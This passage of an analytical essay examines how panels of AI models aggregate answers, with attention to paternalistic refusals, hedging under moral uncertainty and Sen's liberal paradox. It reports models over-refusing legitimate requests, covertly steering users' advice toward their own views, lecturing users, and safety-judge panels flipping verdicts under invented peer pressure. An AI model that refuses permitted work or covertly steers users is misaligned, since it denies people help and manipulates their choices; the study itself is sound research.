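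A panel made of copies of one model would therefore usually vote the same way, even on a question that divides doctors evenly. A mixed panel is more likely to include a member that votes for the patient's choice. In *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics, most models did best on questions of autonomy and justice, and often put these principles above the best medical outcome. Training on medical data made models better at promoting the patient's welfare, so a panel of medically trained models might be more protective than a panel of general models.

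Models can also influence a user's choice in ways that are harder to see than a refusal. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made models pick a side on a personal question, then compared that choice with the advice they gave to users who leaned one way or the other. It found that models covertly steered their advice towards their own opinions. The paper also warns against the opposite fault, in which a model adopts the user's view without testing it and leaves them more confident. A panel that avoided paternalism by always agreeing with the user would have this fault.

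### How combining answers can add caution

Accepting one more warning is a small concession for a member that favors full guidance, because the answer keeps most of that guidance and the user, not the member, has to read it. But small concessions add up. Suppose each of five members favors a different warning. Including a member's own warning raises its score for the answer by 1, and each of the others' warnings lowers that score by 0.3 because the answer becomes longer and less useful. No single warning seems worth opposing. If the panel includes all five, though, each member gains 1 and loses 1.2, so they would all have preferred an answer with no warnings. On a panel of three, each member would gain 1 and lose only 0.6, so a developer can create this problem just by adding members.

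Having a panel decline when its members can't agree can have a similar effect, because a member that wants a refusal can get one by holding out. But developers have good reasons to let a panel decline. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a panel that debates exam questions and can decline to commit to an answer. The option to decline is meant to prevent mistakes, not to protect anyone from their own choices. The panel also treats an unreadable reply as equal support for every option. Counting such replies as votes to refuse would make a panel more restrictive by accident.

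A veto has the most predictable effect, because a panel that refuses whenever any member does must refuse at least as often as its most cautious member. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that models refused 20.0% of legitimate biology research requests overall, but GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. If GPT-5.5 had a veto and answered as it does alone, the panel would refuse at least 57.9% of these requests. These refusals are probably meant to prevent harm to third parties, but a veto would have the same effect on requests that endangered only the user.

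Similar training can also make the members overcautious in the same way, so that they don't correct one another. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested models from seven families on requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with why the rule didn't deserve obedience but still declined to help. The results show that models from different companies can share a habit of refusing, though a refusal is paternalistic only if it is for the user's own good.

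The models in a panel may also share a disapproving tone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and found that most refused on ethical grounds and openly criticised the request. That may be reasonable for a harmful prompt, but if the models respond the same way to risky personal choices, a mixed panel would be no less likely than a single model to lecture the hiker.

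Telling models that they are a committee might change their priorities. In the medical dilemmas of *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models were less likely to choose the option that respected the patient's autonomy when a committee was deciding than when an individual or a medical team was. But they were also less likely to choose the option that best served the patient's welfare, so they were not simply becoming more paternalistic. Part of the difference may be because committees tend to face different questions, such as how to share out scarce treatment.

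### How combining answers can remove caution

A majority vote tends to exaggerate what the panel's members usually do. Suppose three members each refuse a certain kind of request 20% of the time, independently of one another. At least two will refuse only about 10% of the time, so the panel is more permissive than its members. If each refuses 75% of the time, the panel will refuse about 84% of the time. The effect is weaker when members tend to refuse the same requests, but the direction is the same. Majority voting therefore protects users from an unusually cautious member only if most of the others aren't too cautious as well.

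A lone refuser may also be bad at persuading the others. In *RedDebate* (2025), the strongly safety-trained model GPT-OSS answered openly harmful requests with brief refusals and took almost no part in the debate, while the other models went on refining their answers. This probably reduced its influence, because a bare refusal gives the others little to respond to. When Batra and colleagues separated the effects of a message's parts on one of their models, they found that on safety questions another member's reasoning moved the model more than twice as far as that member's bare answer did. If lone refusers are unpersuasive, the hiker is protected from a needlessly cautious member, but a panel may also ignore a member that is right to refuse.

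### Panels compared with their members

No published experiment appears to compare how often panels and their members withhold detail, hedge or add unrequested warnings when they answer users. The closest comparison is about labelling content. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six small open models judged whether prompts, conversations and described actions were safe. The panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four models did. Each model judged every item alone, then again after seeing messages from six invented colleagues.

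| Harmless items wrongly flagged | Average member | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members judge alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Colleagues abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Colleagues all say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

When the members exchanged no messages, voting clearly made the panel less cautious than its average member, partly because a three-to-three tie counted as safe. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have done even better, flagging only 8.6% of the harmless items.

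The second row is more surprising, because the models became more cautious even when their colleagues said nothing. The experiment can't show whether this came from the colleagues' presence or from being asked twice. A model may treat a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. If repetition is the cause, a panel that deliberates over several rounds could become more cautious even when no member argues for caution.

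Voting no longer helped when invented colleagues falsely claimed that a question was dangerous. All six models at first rated a question about the best way to gut a fish as safe, then flagged it after the colleagues did. Overall, models that disagreed with their colleagues switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and to "safe" only 16.8% of the time.

This gap does not show that models in general give way more easily to pressure towards caution. Two of the six models already flagged nearly everything, so they had little room to become more cautious and many chances to resist becoming less so. Among the others, two followed their colleagues almost entirely in one direction, one followed them in both and one hardly moved. The option to flag also came first in the published prompt, and some models favour the first option they read. Some models also gave way to pressure towards permission. When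 a supposed senior reviewer called harmful content safe, one model abandoned its correct verdict 99.4% of the time and another 75.8%.

Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-turbo gave way to the false warnings every time, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in only 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the dataset. The newest, GPT-5.4-mini, gave way more often than GPT-4.1-mini, in 12% to 58% of cases, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

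### Does discussion lead to more refusals?

The invented colleagues did not argue, so these results are weak evidence about real discussions. Batra and colleagues ran real debates, and a third of their questions concerned safety and refusal. On the safety questions with a reference answer, debate was more accurate than a vote on the opening answers, at 89.4% against 87.9% for Qwen and 78.1% against 73.9% for Llama. But debate also ended in unanimous wrong answers more often than the reflection control did, at 10.1% against 6.9% for Qwen and 19.8% against 16.0% for Llama.

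We can't tell from these figures whether debate led to more refusals. The models should have refused 310 of the requests and helped with 130 others that only sounded dangerous, such as how to "crack open a beer". A group that became more likely to refuse any request would do better on the first set and worse on the second, and its overall accuracy could still rise.

The benchmark also has 180 requests that suit the question better, because there are legitimate reasons both to help and to be careful. In one, the user's father takes three medicines from different doctors, and the user asks which interactions to raise with a pharmacist. The researchers do not report how often groups declined such requests before and after debating, but anyone with the debate records could count this.

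Other simulated discussions provide little evidence of a general shift towards caution. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), discussion moved groups by an average of only −0.09 points on the rating scale across 24 set-ups, although individual set-ups varied in both directions. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that simulated advisers rarely changed their core positions. One group was cautious because four of its five advisers preferred a safe policy from the start, and the fifth, who preferred a risky one, eventually accepted their choice.

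Still, discussion can take a group beyond the range of its members' opening views. Standard mathematical models of opinion assume that people move towards a weighted average of one another's views, so a group can never become more cautious than its most cautious member was at the start. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some families of language models break this limit. The shift need not be towards caution, though. The groups in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* accepted more direct harm, and they also put more weight on counting everyone's welfare equally. A panel that gives more weight to welfare might override the hiker's choice for the hiker's own good, or it might count the hiker's freedom as part of that good.

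### Sen's liberal paradox

Even a panel that always respected its members' unanimous preferences could fail to respect people's private choices. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that these two aims can conflict. In his example, there is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and either a prude reads it, a lewd reader reads it, or nobody does.

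The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would most like the prude to read it, because he relishes the thought of the prude's discomfort, and would next most like to read it himself. Now compare the options in pairs:

- If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, that is the prude's own business, so nobody should read it.
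- If the choice is between the lewd reader reading it and nobody reading it, that is the lewd reader's business, so he should read it.
- If the choice is between the two readers, both men prefer that the prude reads it.

Each option loses to another. Nobody reading the book ranks above the prude reading it, which ranks above the lewd reader reading it, which ranks above nobody reading it. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such circles if it accepts every possible set of preferences, follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

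Sen concluded that someone who values liberty may have to give up the Pareto principle. Critics replied that the two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd reader does not. Sen answered that enforcing such a contract would intrude on their private lives. The men's agreement resembles Mongin's spurious unanimity, since the prude wants to protect the lewd reader from the book and the lewd reader wants to inflict it on the prude.

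Franz Dietrich and Christian List extended the problem to judgments in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (2008). In their version, the lewd reader thinks both men should read the book. The prude thinks neither should, but that if the lewd reader does, he should read it himself, to know what the other man has been exposed to. Both therefore accept that if the lewd reader reads the book, the prude should too. If each man decides about his own reading, the group concludes that the lewd reader should read it and the prude should not, which contradicts the statement they both accept.

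Dietrich and List point out that the same conflict can arise when a group gives its experts the final say in their own fields, as a developer might do on a panel. Suppose a medical model decides whether the hiker is fit enough, and a safety model decides whether to provide the route. Both agree that a fit hiker should get the route. The medical model rates the hiker as fit and would provide the route, while the safety model rates the hiker as unfit and would withhold it. The panel then concludes that the hiker is fit and that fit hikers should get the route, but still withholds it.

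If the safety model accepts the medical model's finding before it decides, it must then provide the route, and the contradiction disappears. Dietrich and List found that such deference can avoid the conflict, as can giving members rights only over unconnected questions.

### The members' agreement is not the user's consent

In Sen's example, the people who agree are also the people whose lives are affected. The hiker is usually not a member of the panel, which makes the conflict much easier to produce. Sen needed two people with private rights, because one person's right can't clash directly with a unanimous preference that includes that person's own. With a panel, one user's right is enough. If the hiker has a right to decide about the crossing and all the members prefer to decline, the panel can't respect both.

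The Pareto principle also has less moral force here, because the panel's answer affects the user and not the members. An answer can be Pareto-dominated for the members and still be exactly what the user wanted.

The members' agreement can still be evidence. If several models with separate information all predict avalanches, the hiker has a strong reason to reconsider, and the panel should warn them. But the agreement doesn't give the panel permission to decide for the hiker. The assistant would need the hiker's consent to withhold the route, such as a request made in advance to withhold it if the forecast is bad.

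Giving the hiker a vote would not be enough either, because a panel of three models could outvote them on a question about their own life. A developer who wants to protect the user's autonomy has to decide which questions are the user's to decide and keep the panel from voting on them.

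## When is a compromise that is nobody's first choice still the right decision?

When a panel does decide a question, a middle option can be right even if nobody ranks it first. The best argument for this comes from decisions one person makes alone. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which.

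In a case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a doctor named Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that it isn't the best drug for her patient. Drug A would bring relief, while B and C each have an even chance of curing or killing the patient. The article values a cure at 100, relief at 90 and death at −100, so A is worth 90, and B and C are each worth 0 on average.

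### Hedging between moral theories

Jill is unsure about the facts, but people can also be unsure about what is morally right. Suppose an assistant deciding alone about the winter crossing takes two moral theories seriously. On the autonomy theory, adults may choose what risks to take with their own lives, and an assistant should help them fully. On the protection theory, an assistant should not help anyone do something that could well kill them. Each of the three responses gets a score under each theory.

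| | Autonomy theory | Protection theory | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full guidance (F) | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Declining (D) | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Partial guidance (P) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Neither theory ranks P first, but P is the best bet and remains so as long as the assistant's confidence in the autonomy theory is between 10% and 90%.

A panel member who is unsure which moral theory is right may choose an option that none of the theories would choose. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Susan, who is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is extremely wrong if their welfare matters, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and a third is slightly wrong either way. They argue that Susan should choose the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong.

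A panel that does not hedge can give an answer that no member would give alone. Suppose three members are each 70% confident in the autonomy theory. Each would choose P (worth 8) over F (worth 4). But if they vote on which theory is right and then follow the winner, the autonomy theory wins unanimously and the panel gives full guidance (F).

If one member is certain of the autonomy theory and the other is certain of the protection theory, neither would choose P if it were deciding alone. But a developer who doesn't know which member is right has the same reason to choose P that Jill has to choose drug A, and that reason has nothing to do with being fair to the members.

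The argument depends on P scoring well under both theories. Under a strict autonomy theory, withholding the route might count as disrespectful, and P might score −5. P would then be the best choice only if confidence in that theory were between about 29% and 55%. If half a route plan is worse than either a full plan or a refusal, as the members of Panel B believe, P scores below −10 under both theories, and hedging gives no reason to choose it.

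### Should moral uncertainty count?

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think that uncertainty about basic moral principles makes no difference to what a person should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that what a person should do depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about the facts. Harman argues that otherwise people could excuse wrongdoing by pleading ignorance of basic morality. On this view, if the autonomy theory is true and the facts are clear, the panel should give full guidance no matter how unsure it is about the theory.

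MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure she shouldn't eat any animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens do. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a matter of fact, or about what makes something a person, which is partly a moral question. It would be odd if she had to work out which kind of doubt she has before deciding what to eat.

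Disagreements about the hiker can be mixed in the same way. A member that opposes full guidance may doubt the hiker's skill, people's right to take such risks, or both. Even Weatherson and Harman allow for uncertainty about facts, so they could accept P if the panel's doubts were about the hiker's skill.

### Comparing what is at stake

The averages in the table assume that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on the other. If everything mattered ten times as much under the protection theory, its scores would be −100 for F, 100 for D and 80 for P. D would then average 45 and P 44, so the assistant would decline. It is hard to say what could make one scale correct, especially since at least one of the theories must be false.

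The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory, which would restore the original table. But theories would then have equal influence on each decision, even when the decision is trivial according to one of them. Over time, this can lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt instead suggested equalising how widely each theory's scores vary across all possible options. That requires assigning weights to infinitely many options, and no choice of weights is obviously right.

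A very unlikely theory can also determine the decision if its scores are extreme. Suppose the assistant gives a 1% chance to a theory that scores any help with the crossing at −2,000 and declining at 0, and splits the rest evenly between the original two theories. P is now worth about −12 and declining is worth 0, so the assistant declines. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that averaging over moral theories inherits it from averaging over facts. The assistant could ignore very small probabilities, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one.

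### The moral parliament

Another approach, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *Moral uncertainty*, is to imagine a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

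Suppose the autonomy theory has 60 delegates and the protection theory has 40. If each side votes for its favourite, the delegates expect a 60% chance of F and a 40% chance of D. That lottery is worth 2 to the autonomy delegates and −2 to the protection delegates. Both sides prefer P, which is worth 8 to each, so they all vote for it. If the autonomy delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they could pass F on their own.

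In this example, the autonomy delegates would stop compromising only if they held more than 90 of the 100 seats. The threshold was the same when the assistant averaged the scores, but here each side uses only its own scores, so multiplying the protection theory's scores by ten would change nothing. A fanatical theory with a 1% chance of being true would get one delegate, however extreme its scores were.

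*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies the idea to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 100 delegates.

| Moral view | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams | 30 | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Curry |
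| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Kira would choose the pork pie if she followed the most likely view, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegates strongly object to it. But only 30 delegates consider it permissible, and the result depends on how strongly they object to the other dishes, which the example doesn't specify. Fifty delegates accept the linguine and only ten strongly object to it, so it could plausibly win instead.

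Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging never would. These are middle options that fail the coin-toss test. At least one side would rather vote for its favourite and take its chances, so it would accept one of these compromises only in return for something else.

In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt left out the voting and applied a version of Nash's bargaining solution to moral theories. It had many of the properties they hoped for, but so did a version of averaging that puts the theories on a common scale, and they left open which method is better.

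Ordinary people seem to favour something like Nash's solution when they judge compromises. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the "best compromise" among plans affecting three equal groups. In one scenario, one plan would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first plan has the larger sum of savings (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201), even though two of the groups would prefer the first.

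When the product and sum rules led to different plans and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 matched the product. GPT-4 also favoured the product in such cases. But in the same set of scenarios, when both rules led to the same plan, GPT-4 chose that plan no more often than chance in three of the four versions of the test, so it was probably not following either rule consistently.

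Asking for the "best compromise" may have encouraged people to choose the more equal plan. The groups also had something at stake, such as money, time or years of life, so there was a reason to treat them fairly. Moral theories have no such stake, and neither do the members of an AI panel advising a hiker, so these results don't show that a panel owes its members a compromise.

### Building the parliament from AI models

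Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler have proposed a parliament of AI delegates. In the moral version, one delegate represents duties, another the consequences of actions and a third good character. Each delegate consists of three models, which they call a generator, a modifier and an evaluator. The process has four steps:

1. Each generator writes an answer that fits its delegate's theory.
2. The modifiers take turns revising the other delegates' answers, until every answer has been through all the other delegates.
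3. Every evaluator scores each final answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits its theory.
4. The system weights the scores by the probability of each theory and picks the answer with the highest total.

This could produce an answer that no delegate would have written alone. A modifier gets a bonus for a winning answer only if its own evaluator scores that answer above a threshold, a rule meant to discourage delegates from abandoning their theories to please the others. Ouwerx and colleagues also worry that a delegate might insert its own view while appearing to reject it, for example by writing that refusing to sacrifice one person to save five "would be immoral".

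The last step adds up scores instead of counting votes, which makes the proposal less like Bostrom's parliament than its name suggests. Adding scores also requires someone to decide, again, whether 0.8 on one theory means the same as 0.8 on another. The fixed range does limit fanaticism, because every score must be between 0 and 1.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring step. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 questions and answers that people had scored against the three theories, then tested the models on 20 more. The error was 57.3% lower than when models gave a single score without seeing any examples. The examples alone could explain much of this improvement. The test also doesn't show whether AI delegates would reach good compromises.

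Bostrom's trick, which relies on delegates believing that a lottery will decide the vote, would also be harder to use with real delegates. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice that the most popular option always won, but they can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know this. An AI model might have read about the trick in its training data. The developer could run the lottery for real instead. That wouldn't change the result when every delegate voted for the same compromise, but otherwise it would sometimes select an option with little support.

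A panel that handles each request separately also prevents its delegates from giving way on a request that matters little to them in return for winning one that matters more. Newberry and Ord show that the resulting series of decisions can be worse, according to every theory, than another series the parliament could have chosen. Deciding all the requests together would avoid this but would be far too complicated in practice.

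### Accepting a decision without agreeing with it

A member can prefer full guidance and still think the panel should give partial guidance. In 1962 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim described a similar puzzle about democracy. A voter thinks the government should adopt policy A and votes for it. A machine that always finds the most democratic result counts the votes and picks policy B. As a democrat, the voter now also thinks the government should adopt B. But the government can't adopt both, so the voter seems to hold contradictory views.

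Wollheim answered that the two judgments rest on different kinds of principle. The voter favours A because of what the policy does, and favours B because a fair procedure chose it. He argued that these judgments can be compatible even though nobody could act on both.

Endorsing a procedure is therefore different from endorsing its result. If member 1 of Panel A says it supports the panel's choice of P, it may mean only that the panel should follow its rule. The discussion may not have changed member 1's preference for F, and that preference doesn't show that the panel made a mistake.

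This defence doesn't work for Panel B. A fair procedure is valuable because it settles disagreements, but the members of Panel B agree about P, which they both rank last. They could support the voting rule in general and still agree to set aside this result.

Even Panel A differs from a democracy in why its members might accept the result. Citizens may owe respect to a vote because each has an equal claim to a say in how they are governed, but a model on a panel has no obvious claim of that kind. The model's best reason to accept the panel's decision is that the panel is more likely to be right than the model is, and whether that reason holds depends on the panel's record.

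### Compromises without a principle

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that some compromises are wrong even when both sides would accept them to avoid total defeat. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a law that makes abortion a crime for women born in even years but not odd ones. He called such laws "checkerboard" laws and said they lack integrity, because no coherent set of moral principles could justify the whole law.

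Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, agrees that the law would be bad, but for a simpler reason: a woman's date of birth is no reason to treat her differently. Arbitrary lines can be fine when there is a good reason to draw one somewhere, as with the minimum voting age. Robert Westmoreland also rejects the claim that only integrity can explain what is wrong with checkerboard laws.

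Marmor goes further and argues that lawmakers should not aim for complete moral coherence. Reasonable people disagree deeply about morality, and a fully coherent body of law would have to impose one side's moral view on everyone else. He therefore calls compromise "an important virtue of democratic decision procedures".

A checkerboard policy for the winter crossing would give full guidance to hikers who ask on even days and refuse those who ask on odd days. Dworkin and Marmor would both have reason to reject it. Tossing a coin for each hiker has much the same problem, because two hikers in identical situations could get opposite answers. P at least treats such hikers alike, so a panel might reasonably choose P even when its members would prefer the toss.

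Someone who shares Dworkin's view would still ask what principle supports P. They would ask why the panel withholds the route if hikers may decide for themselves, and why it helps at all if the trip is too dangerous to assist. The panel could answer that it gives general advice freely but leaves out route details it can't verify. If its only answer is that P lies halfway between F and D, the compromise lacks integrity. Marmor would not require one moral theory to justify P, but he would still want a good reason for withholding those particular details.

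Hedging can provide a reason that satisfies both of them. One person who is unsure about the two moral theories can coherently choose P for every such hiker, just as Jill can coherently prescribe drug A. But this works only if P scores well on both theories.

Marmor's argument about respecting disagreement gives less support to P, because it concerns citizens who have to live under the same laws. It could justify a compromise in the general rules for an assistant that millions of people use, since those people disagree about how protective it should be. It gives much less reason to compromise when two models disagree about what one hiker may be told.

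## How can a panel be designed and tested so that it does not choose what its members reject?

Most experiments on panels record only the answer each member picks, which isn't enough to tell Panel A's compromise from Panel B's blunder. To tell them apart, a developer could run the following test on a few hundred realistic requests.

1. Fix the list of options before anyone answers. For the winter crossing, the list would contain F, P, D and a fair coin toss between F and D.
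2. Ask each member, alone, to rank the whole list. Repeat this several times, changing the order of the options.
3. Run the panel. If it writes an answer that isn't on the list, add that answer and collect new solo rankings.
4. Ask each member privately to rank the panel's answer against the alternatives.
5. Have copies of the same models reconsider alone for as many rounds as the panel talked. Combine their answers with the panel's rule and collect their rankings too.
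6. Report separately how often the panel's answer was nobody's first choice and how often it was Pareto-dominated. Calculate both figures from the rankings before the discussion, and again from those after it.

### How stable are the members' rankings?

A single ranking from a model is unreliable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models chose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict, and it took 11 verdicts for the majority to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so these figures are probably worse than usual, but a panel member may find F and P close too.

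The test shuffles the options because repetition can't correct a consistent bias. One of Yagubyan's models preferred the answer labelled as coming first in 21 of the 29 tasks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models often changed their answers to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

Wording also affects how models answer. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) separates this effect from random noise by comparing models' answers to reworded scenarios with their answers to identical scenarios repeated after three to four weeks. If a member's ranking of F and P depends on the wording, the member has no settled preference between them for the panel to violate.

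### What should members say about the result?

The tone of a discussion is a poor guide to what its members would choose, because a friendly transcript can look like a consensus even when no member has changed its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models debated 50 questions of political and social opinion. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies with friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% with hostile instructions. Yet in every type of group, members ended on the option they had started with in at least 92% of comparisons.

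Models that change their answers may not have dropped the reasoning behind the old ones. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", and had scripted colleagues all give the same wrong answer. In three of four models, members that gave in still showed clear traces of the middle step ("Spain") in their internal activity. This doesn't prove that they privately believed their first answer, since a model might work out the middle step from the question and still accept the group's answer.

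Ni and Zou also found that one small model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, but on 89% when they hid that answer. A developer should therefore collect private rankings both with and without showing the member its earlier ranking. Huang and colleagues found that private answers can also shift more than public statements, so a private ranking shows a member's final preference, which may differ from its initial one.

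To find out why a member changed its ranking, the developer can give a fresh copy of that member any new facts from the discussion, but not the other members' answers. If the fresh copy also ranks P first, the facts probably explain the change. If it doesn't, conformity is more likely.

### Why some members should reflect alone

Models often change their answers just because someone asks again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o reconsidered 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which they had disagreed. They changed 37% of their answers when they saw nothing from one another, 47% when they saw one another's answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasons.

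The control should also use the same instructions as the panel. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when told to reconsider but 8.8% when told to answer again.

Hao and colleagues also counted how often a copy moved to an answer that no copy had given at the start. This happened in 295 of 5,200 cases when the copies saw only one another's answers, and in 38 when they also saw the reasons. A new answer could win a vote only if several copies moved to it, so it would become the group's answer even less often.

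The control also shows whether the discussion was worth having. Across all 4,900 questions in the study, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both when the copies reflected alone and when they read one another's reasons, but reading the reasons used 57% more text. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 models and found that debate was no more accurate than a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one small model solved 48.3% of a set of hard maths problems when it corrected itself alone, but 20.7% when it debated.

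Debate between different models can do better than reflection by a single model. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), Llama 3 and Gemma 2 scored 79.7% after debating each other, while the better of the two scored 74.6% after three rounds of reflection.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A two-member panel answers 200 requests and chooses P every time. In 160 cases the members rank the options as Panel A's members do, so P is a compromise, and in 40 they rank them as Panel B's do, so P is dominated. In 30 of those 40, the members find a good reason for P during the discussion and both come to rank it first. Whenever a member compares P with another option, it has a 15% chance of reporting the wrong preference. The list leaves out the coin toss to keep the arithmetic short.

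| What the developer collects | P appears to be nobody's first choice | P appears to be Pareto-dominated |
|---|---|---|
| One solo ranking from each member | 160 | 75 |
| Eleven solo rankings from each member | 199 | 41 |
| Eleven private rankings from each member after the discussion | 169 | 11 |

With one ranking from each member, noise raises the count of dominated choices from 40 to 75. Most of the extra cases are sensible compromises. Member 1 of Panel A prefers F to P, so if member 2 reports the same preference by mistake, F seems to dominate P. A similar mistake by member 1 makes D seem to dominate P. Together these errors make about 24% of the compromises look dominated. Taking the majority of 11 reports on each comparison removes nearly all of these errors.

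The number falls from 41 to 11 because both members changed their minds in 30 cases. A developer who looked only at the opening rankings would count all 30 as failures. The reflection control might show that some of these changes were not caused by the discussion. If members reflecting alone came to prefer P in 12 of the 40 cases, for example, the discussion would account for only about 18 of the 30 changes.

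Even if a real test found no dominated choices in 200 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the result would not prove that the panel is safe.

### What is known about decision rules?

Researchers have mostly compared decision rules by accuracy, not by whether the members prefer the result. Kaesberg and colleagues found that requiring agreement worked 2.8% better than voting on knowledge questions, but voting worked 13.2% better on reasoning questions. These averages come from a small model, Llama 3 8B. On one of the three reasoning tests, a set of murder mysteries, the model had trouble following the instructions for reaching agreement.

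With the larger 70B model, agreement did slightly better than voting on the mysteries (60.9% to 59.6%). Voting did much better only on a reading test (69.9 to 56.4). The general advice to vote on reasoning tasks therefore rests mainly on that one test.

Having members work separately at the start seems more promising. In the same study, having every member draft an answer alone raised the small model's accuracy on one reasoning test by about 3.3 points, and letting members see one another's solutions without discussing them raised it by 7.4 points. A panel that starts by collecting solo rankings already has the independent answers this requires.

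*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement for consensus and scores every answer that appears during a debate. An answer gains more points when a member switches to it than when a member keeps it, and the method treats answers that members abandon as less likely to be right. After one round, its two versions averaged 64.4% and 61.4% across eight benchmarks, compared with 55.7% and 54.1% for majority voting.

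Those benchmarks all had right answers, and the method treats a change of answer as a sign of improvement. Hao and colleagues' results make that doubtful. Of the changes they attributed to seeing other members' answers, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. One version of Free-MAD tries to avoid this problem by telling members to look for flaws and not to follow the majority. But if both members of Panel B still switched from their favourites to P, each switch would raise P's score.

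More members or cleverer weighting may not help either. The nine judges on the panel Kohli tested were worth about two independent votes, and five of them were enough to reach 90% of that. No weighting method stable enough to rely on closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one task and beat it on the other three. All four were classification or preference tasks, and models may be more independent when they write long answers.

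A developer can therefore consider using one model, which can't be outvoted into an answer it rejects. But then nothing checks that model's biases, and the developer needs a way to tell which model is best.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to show members what the others chose alone. This largely restored the accuracy of eight of the nine models that Sheshanarayana and colleagues tested. Without this information, Gemini-3.5-Flash was wrong 77% of the time about what most of the other members had privately decided. The ninth model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 59.8% of the time after the ambiguous comments but only 56.1% of the time after seeing the real decisions. Accurate information can also encourage members to follow a mistaken majority.

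Designers can also limit a panel to its members' own proposals, recorded before they talk. If each member proposes its favourite, the result is always somebody's first choice, so it can't be Pareto-dominated. However, this rule also excludes good compromises that nobody proposed. For example, if P is worth 8 under both moral theories but neither member ranks it first, the panel still has to choose F or D.

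Voting on whole packages prevents a panel from assembling a set of safeguards that nobody wanted, but the number of packages doubles with each added safeguard. Votes can also split between packages. In the earlier panel of eleven, the three members who wanted no safeguards would beat the eight who wanted three each, because the eight wanted different packages. Ranked voting reduces this problem, but majority preferences can then form a cycle. If three members rank the options F-P-D, P-D-F and D-F-P, majorities prefer F to P, P to D, and D to F.

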